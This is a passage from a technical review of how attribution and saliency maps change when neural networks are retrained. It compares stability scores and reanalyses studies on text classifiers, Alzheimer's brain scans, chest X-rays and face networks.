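MeGe has the opposite weakness. A method that traces the edges of the photograph without using the model has a MeGe of 1, because it gives the same map every time. ReCo partly guards against this, since the distances would all be zero and no threshold could separate them, so it is useful to report both scores. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients had a slightly higher MeGe than RISE (0.58 versus 0.56) but a much lower ReCo (0.11 versus 0.52).

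Fel and colleagues tested the scores by deliberately damaging models. They added noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers in some models and trained others with the same percentages of wrong labels. Across 175 models, MeGe and ReCo tended to fall as the damage increased. They also measured faithfulness by checking whether removing the pixels a map marks as important lowers the prediction. This score barely changed, which makes sense because a map can faithfully show what a bad model does.

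### Rationale consistency

MeGe is lower whenever maps change, even if the models really do work differently. Atanasova and colleagues avoid this with *rationale consistency*, which requires two models' maps to be similar only to the extent that the models process the input similarly. It is the counterpart for retraining of their dataset consistency, which compares texts within one model. For two models $f_s$ and $f_p$ with activations $h_s$ and $h_p$, the score is a Spearman correlation over the texts $x_i$:

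$$\rho\Big(d\big(h_s(x_i),h_p(x_i)\big),\; d\big(A(f_s,x_i),A(f_p,x_i)\big)\Big).$$

The score is high if the maps differ most on the texts where the activations differ most. It depends only on the order of the distances, so maps that change a lot after retraining can score as well as maps that change a hundred times less.

For each architecture and task, Atanasova and colleagues trained five models from different seeds and added five untrained models with random weights, so that the comparisons would include both similar and very different models. The table shows results for the versions of the gradient methods that discard the sign of each word's score.

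| Model and task | Random scores | LIME | Shapley values | Occlusion | Gradient | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, reviews | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Transformer, tweets | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CNN, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
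| CNN, reviews | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These correlations are mostly higher than those for dataset consistency, especially for the CNN. No method is best in every case. Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion did best for the LSTM on all tasks, but in their results it did so only on the film reviews. LIME is slightly ahead on sentence pairs, and the gradient is clearly ahead on tweets.

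Random scores contain no information about the model, yet they reach 0.43 on the CNN's film reviews, higher than any result for the Transformer except LIME on sentence pairs. The length of the reviews may be responsible, because both distances can depend on how many words a text has. Random scores had almost no correlation for the Transformer or the LSTM. The Transformer reads at most 512 words or word fragments, so many long reviews reach it at the same length, and for the LSTM the researchers used only the activation behind the prediction. LIME's 0.58 on the CNN's reviews is only a modest improvement over the 0.43 for random scores.

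The untrained models can also produce a high score. Suppose half of the comparisons are between two trained models and half are between a trained and an untrained one. Both distances are small in the first half and large in the second, but the two are unrelated within each half. The Spearman correlation over all comparisons is then about 0.75. A researcher might conclude that the maps follow the differences between retrained models, when they only distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Calculating the correlation only for pairs of trained models would avoid this mistake.

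Activation distances can be misleading too. Suppose a network's two hidden neurons have activations 3 and 0, and retraining swaps their roles, so the activations become 0 and 3. The two networks compute the same function and can have identical maps, but their activations are far apart. This matters less for the Transformer, because all its runs start from the same pre-trained model, so its neurons may largely keep their roles.

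### Scores for text models

Researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium have studied pools of a hundred or more language models. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French Transformer, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. Every run started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights of the final classification layers, the order of the texts and the neurons that dropout switched off.

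They wanted to compare only models that are equally good, because a worse model might have different maps for an obvious reason. If $a$ and $b$ are the highest and lowest accuracies in a pool, $p$ is their average and $n$ is the number of test texts, they calculate

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

and accept the pool if $z$ is below 1.96. The full pool of 200 failed this test, with accuracies from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 most accurate models, from 95.4% to 96.6%, passed. The paper gives a comfortable p-value of 0.32 for them, but with 1,000 test articles the formula gives $z \approx 1.94$, only just below the limit. The researchers also used only texts to which all the models assign the same label.

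They computed LRP maps of two short news texts for these 100 models. To measure how similar the maps of each text were, they joined 50 maps into one long list and the other 50 into another, correlated the two lists, and repeated this with 10,000 different splits. The correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. For one news text, the maps from two seeds mainly marked punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the map from a third marked political actors such as "parties" and "government". All three models classified the text correctly.

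In a follow-up, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compared two ways to summarise such a pool. Let $a_{s,w}$ be the score that the model from seed $s$ gives to word $w$. The signal is the variance of the average map across the words, and the noise is the variance of each word's score across the seeds, averaged over the words:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{mean}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}_w\big(\mathrm{Var}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)} .$$

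This signal-to-noise ratio is high if the average map clearly favours some words and each word's score changes little between runs. The alternative score is the average correlation between each map and the mean map. Bogaert and colleagues built small artificial examples to find where each score fails. The pairs of four-word maps below show the same effects.

| Two maps of one text | SNR | Correlation with the mean map |
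|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 2, 2) | infinite | 1 |
| (6, 6, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (6, 2, 4, 0) and (2, 6, 0, 4) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

All three pairs have the mean map (4, 4, 2, 2). In the second pair, the maps agree about which words matter more, but one is 4 units higher throughout. The third pair is the second with the scores for the second and fourth words swapped between maps, so its maps disagree about the most important word. The two pairs have the same SNR because the swap changes neither the mean map nor the spread of any word's scores. The correlation reflects the disagreement in the third pair but not the constant difference in the second.

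Noise is also an average over words, so it does not show whether one word or every word is unstable. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation for comparing models or settings, and box plots to show how each word's score varies across seeds. The SNR is also above zero when the scores contain no signal. If every score is independent random noise with variance $v$, the mean of $m$ maps still varies across words, with a variance of about $v/m$. This variance counts as signal, so the SNR is about $1/m$, which is only 0.01 with 100 models but 0.2 with five.

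The correlation needs a correction too, because every map is part of its own mean. In the third pair above, each map has a correlation of 0.45 with the mean, but the two maps have a correlation of −0.6 with each other. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by calculating the mean from 90% of the models and comparing it with the maps of the remaining 10%, until every map has had its turn. To average the correlations $\rho_s$, they convert each one to $F_s = \mathrm{arctanh}(\rho_s)$, which makes their distribution closer to a bell curve. If the converted values have mean $\bar F$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the confidence interval is

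$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F-\frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\; \tanh\!\left(\bar F+\frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right].$$

More models make the interval narrower, but longer texts do not necessarily do so.

They applied this to CamemBERT with all its weights trained, and to a version with everything frozen except the classification layers. The frozen version's LRP maps were clearly more stable. When they kept only the seven highest scores in each map for a short text, the maps of 100 frozen models included only ten different words in total, while the maps of the fully trained models included most of the words in the text.

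Even after this correction, the correlation with the mean map makes a pool look more stable than a comparison of individual maps does. If every two maps have a correlation of $r$, the correlation of one map with the mean of $k$ others is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt r$ as $k$ grows. With 99 other maps, correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 between individual maps become 0.38 and 0.64. The two 2024 results would therefore look considerably better under the newer score, although the maps would be the same. A user who trains one model and sees one map is probably more interested in the lower figures, since these describe how much another run would agree.

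Like the average map of a class, the mean map of a pool can hide separate groups. If half of the runs give one map and the other half give a second map, uncorrelated with the first and equal in variance, every map has a correlation of about 0.71 with the mean. The result is the same in a pool where all pairs have a correlation of 0.5. Bogaert and colleagues mention that such groups are possible but don't say whether their own pools contain them.

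In this group's most recent paper, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) created 10,000 ten-word sentences in which only a first name determines the class, "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They trained an English Transformer, RoBERTa, 200 times and kept 100 models, all of which classified the test sentences perfectly. The correlation of the LRP maps with the mean map was close to 1, and the maps gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered the correlation slightly, although the name still determined the class. These results show that LRP maps of a Transformer can be almost perfectly stable on such a simple task.

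They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identifies the second class. LRP can assign relevance only to words that are present, so there is no correct word for it to mark. The correlation for this class fell to around 0.7, compared with about 0 for random maps. The remaining similarity seems to come mainly from position, because the average relevance was highest at the beginning and end of the sentences and near the replaced word. Maps can therefore correlate at 0.7 even when no word explains the class. This makes random maps too low a baseline. Maps of other sentences of the same length would be a better one, because they would show how much of the agreement comes from position.

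Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks and found a larger difference in stability than in either experiment with names. The models reached 99.8% accuracy at distinguishing astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and about 96% on the French news and opinion task. They suggest that the maps of scientific abstracts are more stable because vocabulary differs more clearly between the two fields. The French articles were also more than twice as long on average, and the French task used a different language model, so vocabulary may not be the only reason.

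### What raises and lowers each score

The table uses the cases worked out above, and the values in the last column refer to those examples.

| Score | High when | Low when | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based consistency | A classifier cannot tell which model produced a map | The maps differ systematically, even by very little | An added constant of 0.001 reduces it to 0 |
| MeGe | Models that classify an input correctly rank its elements in the same order | The ranking changes between models | A method that ignores the model gets 1 |
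| ReCo | Maps differ more when only one of the models is correct | Maps differ equally whether or not both models are correct | One extreme distance can raise it to 0.90 |
| Rationale consistency | Maps differ most where activations differ most | Changes in maps are unrelated to changes in activations | Including untrained models can produce 0.75 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | The average map has strong contrasts and each word's score varies little | Scores vary between runs, even by a constant for the whole map | It stays at 0.25 when the maps start to disagree about the most important word |
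| Correlation with the mean map | Each map has the same pattern as the average of the others | The pattern changes between runs | Two unrelated groups of maps get about 0.71 |

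## Retraining experiments on medical and face images

The main retraining experiments on medical and face images date from 2019 to 2021 and compared two to 20 networks, far fewer than the 100 language models of Bogaert and colleagues. In some experiments the maps hardly changed, while in others they differed more between training runs than between patients.

### Ten networks trained on the same brain scans

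Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained one network ten times to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They used 969 MRI scans of 344 people, registered to a template, and set aside 30 people from each group for testing. The architecture, data and settings stayed the same across runs, and only random elements changed, such as the initial weights and the order of the scans. Balanced accuracy ranged from 83.06% to 90.12% and averaged 86.74%.

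For each run and attribution method, they averaged the maps of all correctly classified patients and divided the average by its highest value. They did the same for correctly classified healthy people, and measured the L2 distance between the averages from different runs. They also ranked the brain regions by their sum of absolute scores and by the density and gain that Böhle and colleagues used. For each ranking, they calculated how much the top 10 regions overlapped between runs.

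| Method | L2 distance, patients | L2 distance, healthy people | Overlap by sum | Overlap by density | Overlap by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2,241 | 2,196 | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 1,992 | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Gradient times input | 3,102 | 3,145 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 30,774 | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

LRP had the best value in four of the five columns. The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) therefore reports that it performed best overall, although guided backpropagation was more repeatable for healthy people. Eitel and Ritter do not name the LRP rule they used, so it is unclear which version of LRP produced this result. Part of LRP's advantage could also come from insensitivity to the network.

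The overlaps by sum overstate how well the maps agree. Large regions such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum received the most attribution simply because of their size, so they tend to be in the top ten after every run. Guided backpropagation had an overlap of 96.6% by this measure, yet only some of its ten average maps highlighted the hippocampus, which is a large difference for a researcher who wants to know whether that region matters. Density and gain correct for region size, and all four methods had lower overlaps on both.

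The printed overlaps also seem slightly too high. Two top-ten lists can overlap only in steps of 10%, and ten runs form 45 pairs, so the average must be a multiple of 10/45, or about 0.222%. It could be 72.44% or 72.67%, for example, but not 72.6%. All twelve printed values fit an average over a full ten-by-ten grid, which includes each run compared with itself. Without these perfect matches, the average overlap among the ten regions with the highest gain drops from 78.0% to 75.6% for LRP and from 46.4% to 40.4% for gradient times input. The order of the methods stays the same.

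L2 distance is a poor way to compare a coarse method with a fine one. Suppose two maps each have one bright spot and the spots do not overlap. If each spot is a single voxel with a score of 1, the distance is 1.4. If each spot covers 1,000 such voxels, the distance is 44.7, although the maps disagree just as completely. Occlusion moves a large patch over the scan, so it produces large spots, which may explain why its distances are about ten times as high. When the maps were compared by region, occlusion was more repeatable than gradient times input.

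### Masks that make patients look healthy

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with scans from the same database, ADNI. Their inputs were maps of the probability that each voxel contains grey matter, which Alzheimer's patients gradually lose. Instead of LRP, they used an optimised mask, which artificially restores grey matter in as few places as possible until the network classifies patients as healthy. If $X(u)$ is the grey-matter probability at voxel $u$ and $m(u)$ is the value of the mask, the altered scan is

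$$X'(u) = m(u)\,X(u) + \big(1-m(u)\big).$$

Where the mask is 1, the scan is unchanged, and where it is 0, the voxel becomes pure grey matter. An optimiser adjusts the mask to lower the network's score for Alzheimer's disease, with penalties for changing many voxels and for scattered, uneven changes. Because the scans were registered, one mask could be used for all correctly classified patients.

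They trained networks on five folds of the data, and trained five networks on the first fold with different initial weights. Balanced accuracy on the test scans was between 86% and 90% for the five folds. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a later review, reports that performance did not change between retrainings.

The researchers compared masks in two ways. The first, a measure of dissimilarity, is the probability of Alzheimer's disease that a network still assigns to a patient after the researchers apply a mask made for something else, such as another network. A high probability means that the mask has little effect. The second, a measure of similarity, is the cosine similarity of two lists, one for each mask, of how strongly that mask changes each of 120 brain regions.

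| Masks compared | Remaining probability (dissimilarity) | Similarity by region |
|---|---|---|
| Networks from different folds | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Networks from different runs on one fold | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Different patients, one network | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Different scans of one patient, one network | 0.11 | 0.94 |

A mask that led one network to classify patients as healthy left a retrained network assigning them an average 82% probability of Alzheimer's disease. Both measures also indicate that retraining changed the masks more than switching patients did. The method itself seems fairly stable. For a given network, masks made from ADNI scans and from a separate Australian data set had regional similarities between 0.89 and 0.99, and each mask worked almost perfectly on the other data set.

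The comparison with different patients is less secure because those masks came from single scans. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues made the penalties 100 times as strong for such masks to keep them from fitting one scan too closely, and this also affects how similar the masks are. The networks did rely on some of the same anatomy. In all five folds, the five most strongly changed regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the area next to it. The amygdala appeared in three of the five lists and the putamen in only one.

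### Averages and single maps

Averages by region looked stable in a much larger experiment. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) used brain scans of 12,314 people without a known mental illness. They trained a network 20 times to sort the scans into ten groups by age and sex, each time on a new random split of the data. With 10,000 people in the training set, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

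They calculated the relevance of each brain region with gradients and with an occlusion method that removes whole brain networks from the scan. For most regions, the average relevance varied little across the 20 repetitions, apart from a few outlying runs. The ranking of the regions varied somewhat more. Abrol and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the gradient and occlusion results, but they averaged both over all repetitions first, so this figure does not measure agreement between runs. Changing the data made the test only moderately stricter than retraining alone, because two random sets of 10,000 people from a group of 12,314 share about 8,100 people.

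Eitel and Ritter also compared averages over many people, and such averages can be stable when a single patient's maps are not. To see why, suppose that each map is the sum of four unrelated patterns: a general pattern that occurs for every patient in every run, a pattern specific to the patient, a pattern specific to the run, and a pattern that occurs only for this patient in this run. Let $g$, $p$, $q$ and $e$ be their respective shares of the map's squared length, so that they add up to 1. Two runs' maps of one patient then have a cosine similarity of $g+p$. If we average the maps of the same $n$ patients within each run, the similarity of the two averages is

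$$\frac{g + p/n}{g + q + (p+e)/n} .$$

Averaging over many patients nearly removes $p$ and $e$, but leaves $g$ and $q$ untouched. The following two invented cases have 30 patients each.

| Main source of variation | $g$ | $p$ | $q$ | $e$ | Similarity for one patient | Similarity of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that occur for one patient in one run | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
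| Patterns specific to the patient or the run | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

In the first case, a researcher would see nearly the same average map after each run, while a doctor would see quite different maps of the same patient. In the second, the average maps are less stable than the individual ones, because each network adds its own pattern to every person's map. Some of Eitel and Ritter's networks may have added such a pattern with guided backpropagation, since three of the ten average maps showed a lot of attribution in the cerebellum.

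The average also depends on which people it includes. Eitel and Ritter included only correctly classified people, and the number misclassified varied somewhat between runs. Part of the distance between two averages could therefore come from the selection of patients. Comparing one person's maps across all runs that classified this person correctly would avoid this problem and answer the doctor's question more directly. Eitel and Ritter's data would allow this comparison, because they calculated a map for every person in the test set in each run.

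### Single chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared maps of single images in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained two InceptionV3 networks to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and two to detect pneumonia, all starting from weights learned on ImageNet. Given a random X-ray with the disease and one without it, the two pneumothorax networks ranked the diseased one higher 88.9% and 90.7% of the time, and the two pneumonia networks did so 93.6% and 94.0% of the time.

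They tested eight methods, not including LRP, and measured the SSIM between the two networks' maps of each X-ray. XRAI was the best and SmoothGrad the worst. XRAI divides an image into regions and builds its map from the regions with the highest integrated-gradients scores.

Arun and colleagues required an SSIM above 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. On pneumothorax, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM (a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation) passed. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation also passed. The 0.5 limit is arbitrary, because some methods produce similar maps even for different images. A better reference level is the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from a single network, which Arun and colleagues had calculated for another test.

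| Method and disease | Same X-ray, two networks | Different X-rays, one network |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.314 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 |

On pneumothorax, even XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two networks were hardly more alike than one network's maps of different X-rays. They were also less alike than XRAI's maps from a trained and a fully randomised network, which had an SSIM of 0.814, so XRAI may be insensitive to what a network has learned. For both diseases, SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two networks were less alike than its maps of different X-rays. Only XRAI on pneumonia produced maps of the same X-ray that were clearly more alike than its maps of different X-rays. Guided Grad-CAM passed the 0.5 limit on pneumothorax, but its maps of different X-rays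 had an average SSIM of 0.627.

Arun and colleagues also compared the methods with networks trained to mark the diseased area. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax and 0.802 on pneumonia, and only XRAI on pneumonia scored higher. This is a demanding standard for an attribution map because the marking networks learned from areas that people had drawn, so every run had the same target, whereas the classifiers learned only whether the disease was present. Marked areas are also usually small, and the large blank area around them raises the SSIM.

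The experiment used only two networks for each disease, so it can't show how much the result depends on the particular pair. The standard deviations that Arun and colleagues report, such as 0.092 for XRAI on pneumothorax, measure the spread across X-rays, not across training runs. But their low scores fit the results of Watson and colleagues, whose simple classifier could often identify which chest X-ray network had produced a map.

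### Exchanging masks between face networks

In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks* (2020), Crawford, Margalit and colleagues reported that LRP maps of single photographs appeared stable. They studied 20 VGG-16 networks, ten pretrained on ImageNet to recognize general objects and ten on VGGFace to recognize faces. They then trained each network further on 1,515 greyscale photographs of 101 people, either to identify the person or to classify the person's gender. Each combination of pretraining and task had five networks, which started with different weights in the last layer. All 20 were more than 98% accurate.

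For each person's front-facing photograph, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the LRP maps of each pair of networks. Maps from networks with the same pretraining were the most alike. Among networks that differed only in their initial weights, the maps varied most for gender classifiers pretrained on ImageNet.

They also tested whether one network's map marks pixels that another network needs. They covered the pixels with the highest absolute relevance in each photograph, gradually increased the share covered, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. They did this with a network's own maps and with maps from other networks. If the maps mark equally important pixels, accuracy should fall equally with either. They summarised the result as the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means a larger loss of accuracy.

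Maps from networks with other initial weights did about as much damage as a network's own, with no statistically significant difference for identity ($p = 0.19$) or gender ($p = 0.77$). Maps from networks with different earlier training did significantly less damage in three of the four combinations, so the test could detect larger differences. The exception was again the gender classifiers that had started from ImageNet. Their maps varied most between initialisations, yet exchanging them made no clear difference, so masks can do similar damage even if the maps differ. For example, covering the left eye might reduce accuracy as much as covering the right.

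A mask from a different person's photograph would be a useful baseline. The photographs all show faces from the front, so the eyes and nose are in roughly the same places. If another person's mask did nearly as much damage, the experiment would mainly show that faces have important parts in common.

The experiment is also a mild test of retraining, because Crawford and colleagues froze all the convolutional layers and retrained only the last layer, called the readout. Networks with the same earlier training therefore detected the same features and could differ only in how they weighted them. Training this single layer is a form of logistic regression, in which different starting points lead towards equally good and usually similar solutions. The support vector machine in Watson and colleagues' experiment is much like this, and it also had very stable maps.

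For the same reason, the stability of the maps across initialisations is not evidence that the networks avoid relying too much on spurious correlations, although Crawford and colleagues suggest it is. If the frozen layers detect a misleading feature, such as a hairstyle that happens to be common among the men in the photographs, all five readouts can use it.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Networks | What changed between runs | What the researchers compared | Result |
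|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eitel and Ritter | 10 | Initial weights and order of scans | Average maps of many people | LRP mostly the most repeatable of four methods |
| Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues | 5 on one fold | Initial weights | One mask for all patients | Less alike than masks of different patients |
| Abrol and colleagues | 20 | Split of the data | Average relevance by region | Little variation for most regions |
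| Arun and colleagues | 2 for each disease | Random elements of fine-tuning | Maps of single X-rays | SSIM from 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Crawford and colleagues | 5 for each combination | Initial weights of the last layer | LRP maps of single faces | No significant effect on masking |

The disagreement between the two Alzheimer's studies needs the most explanation, since they used the same database and equally accurate networks. One reason for it is that they made different comparisons. Eitel and Ritter ranked four methods against each other, and LRP could rank first even if its maps changed more between runs than between patients. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues did compare changes between runs with changes between patients, but only for their masks. Neither group applied the other's method, so both conclusions could be correct.

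Another likely reason is how the studies treated the two halves of the brain. Eitel and Ritter combined each left region with its right counterpart and randomly mirrored scans during training. A network that switched from the left hippocampus to the right one would still have the same region in its top ten. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used an atlas that treats the left and right hippocampus as separate regions, so the same switch would reduce the similarity.

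Optimised masks can also magnify small differences between networks. Suppose $L$ and $R$ measure how much a patient's left and right hippocampus have shrunk, and both equal 1. One network calculates $1.0L + 0.9R$ and another $0.9L + 1.0R$, and both diagnose Alzheimer's disease if the result is above 0.95. Under the basic LRP rule, their maps are (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. For the first network, restoring the left hippocampus lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.9 and changes the diagnosis, while restoring the right one lowers it only to 1.0, which does not. The reverse is true for the second network. The smallest masks therefore have no region in common, and each fails on the other network, although the two networks have almost the same weights.

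These masks identify the smallest change that alters the diagnosis. That is worth knowing, but a large difference between masks does not prove that the networks use very different evidence. Restored scans can also look unlike any scan in the training data. The 2022 review warns that this may make a network's predictions, and the maps based on them, unreliable.

The amount of data could also matter. Eitel and Ritter trained on scans of 248 people, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues on scans of about 370 in each fold. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspect that their networks had too few examples to learn stable features, and suggest using more data or better initial weights. Abrol and colleagues' steadier results, with 10,000 people, are consistent with this. But those results also come from a different task and from averages by region, so they don't show that the additional data made them steadier.

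More recent work again found that summaries by region are steadier than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as known that attribution maps vary with the training seed. To find shortcuts, its method compares how networks trained for different purposes score the regions of an image. When the researchers retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 networks from several seeds, two of their three correlations remained highly stable, and the third was slightly less stable. It may therefore be possible to get a repeatable answer about whether a network generally relies on a particular region, even if the individual heatmaps change.

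A fixed seed can hide such changes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests attribution maps on a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, with the random seeds set to 42. This helps others reproduce the same networks and maps, but the networks would have to be retrained with other seeds to show whether the maps of a given X-ray depend on that choice.

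## Which parts of training change the maps most

Retraining usually changes several sources of randomness at once. In Loncour and colleagues' experiments, for example, a single seed controlled the initial weights, the order of the texts and dropout, so the results can't show which of the three changed the maps. To find out, researchers have to vary one source and hold the others fixed.

The initial weights determine where training starts. The order of the data determines which examples share a mini-batch, the small group used for a single weight update. Dropout normally acts only during training, so it does not make the maps of a finished model random.

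In a linear model, the starting weights can change the map even when the order of the data does not. Suppose again that $x_2$ is exactly twice $x_1$ in all the training data, and that a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to output $6x_1$. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 6$ are correct. Every training example moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so training never changes their component along the perpendicular direction (2, −1). A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.2, 2.4), and one that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3.2, 1.4). For the input (1, 2), both output 6, but their maps under the basic LRP rule are (1.2, 4.8) and (3.2, 2.8). Shuffling the data changes neither result. In a deep network the order can matter too, because each update changes how the network responds to later examples.

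### The near-optimal set

A comparison of maps is most informative when the models are about equally good. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the models that an architecture can represent, $L(f)$ the error of model $f$ on data not used for training, and $L^*$ the lowest error of any model in $\mathcal F$. The near-optimal set for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}.$$

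The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" to machine learning in 2001 for cases in which several models fit the same data equally well but explain them differently. Researchers call a set of models that fit the data equally well a Rashomon set.

Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network. Researchers train a pool of models and keep those whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in the pool. If the best model is 90% accurate and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, they keep every model with an accuracy of at least 87%. The kept models include only those this training procedure can reach, and one unusually good model can shrink their number considerably.

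### Varying one source at a time

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 80 pools of 100 networks each. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in the dropout, or in all three. The pools covered five data sets and mini-batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples.

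Three of the data sets were tables of numbers: ISOLET (617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters), Optical Digits (64 values per handwritten digit) and Waveform (21 values per simulated signal). The network for these was fully connected, with two hidden layers. The other two data sets were the image collections Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and the network for these was ResNet-20, a convolutional network.

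They computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. For each pair of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for an input, they measured the top-k overlap of the maps, with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the elements. They used ten tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03.

On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights differed and higher when only the order of the data or the dropout differed. Varying all three gave results close to varying the initial weights alone. The four attribution methods, including LRP, showed the same trends, as did the four mini-batch sizes and the four values of k. On the images, overlap differed much less between these sources of randomness. Apicella and colleagues present the overlaps as graphs and describe them in general terms, so their evidence is stronger for how the sources rank than for how much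 they differ.

The size of the near-optimal set was a poor guide to how much the maps differed. On tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced the smallest sets but also the lowest overlap. The sets were small because the accuracies were more spread out. With mini-batches of 32 on ISOLET, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when the initial weights varied and 0.9 when only dropout did. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A tolerance of 0.03 then keeps about 26 networks when the initial weights vary and 79 when only dropout does.

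On the image datasets, the overlap between maps hardly changed with the accuracy tolerance. This was partly to be expected, because accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore already included nearly every network, and raising it to 0.03 added almost none. The flat results on CIFAR-10 are more informative because the set of included networks grew more gradually there. Within this range of tolerances, a stricter accuracy requirement would not have made the image maps more stable.

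The expected chance overlap between two maps is $k/d$ at any map size, which gives 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.095 on Waveform (2 of 21 features). Apicella and colleagues suggest that overlap on images may also be higher by chance, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 scores and the top 10% of a tabular map only a handful, although ISOLET's contains about 62. Larger maps are more likely to share at least one element, but size mainly affects the spread around the expected overlap, which is about 0.016 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on Waveform.

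A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that they used one architecture for all the tabular data sets and the other for all the image data sets. The smaller gap on images could therefore come from the data, the number of inputs or the network. Optical Digits helps a little to separate these explanations, because it is a tabular data set whose 64 values are the pixels of an 8 × 8 image. If it follows the general tabular pattern, image content alone does not make the gap disappear.

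The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.001 for the tabular data and 0.1 for the images. Both kinds of training used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so slowly erases what remains of the starting weights. We can estimate this effect for weight directions that the data do not determine, like (2, −1) in the linear example. With mini-batches of 32 and a constant learning rate, training would remove only about 2% of the starting value on ISOLET but practically all of it on CIFAR-10. The networks for tabular data may therefore have kept more of their initial weights simply because of these settings.

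Apicella and colleagues used seed 0 whenever they held the initial weights fixed, so those pools show the effect of data order or dropout from only one starting point. On Waveform, average accuracy was 83.2% to 83.9% from this starting point and 84.0% to 84.5% when the initial weights varied, so seed 0 may be a slightly worse starting point than average. Repeating the experiment from several fixed starting points would show whether the maps from seed 0 were unusually alike.

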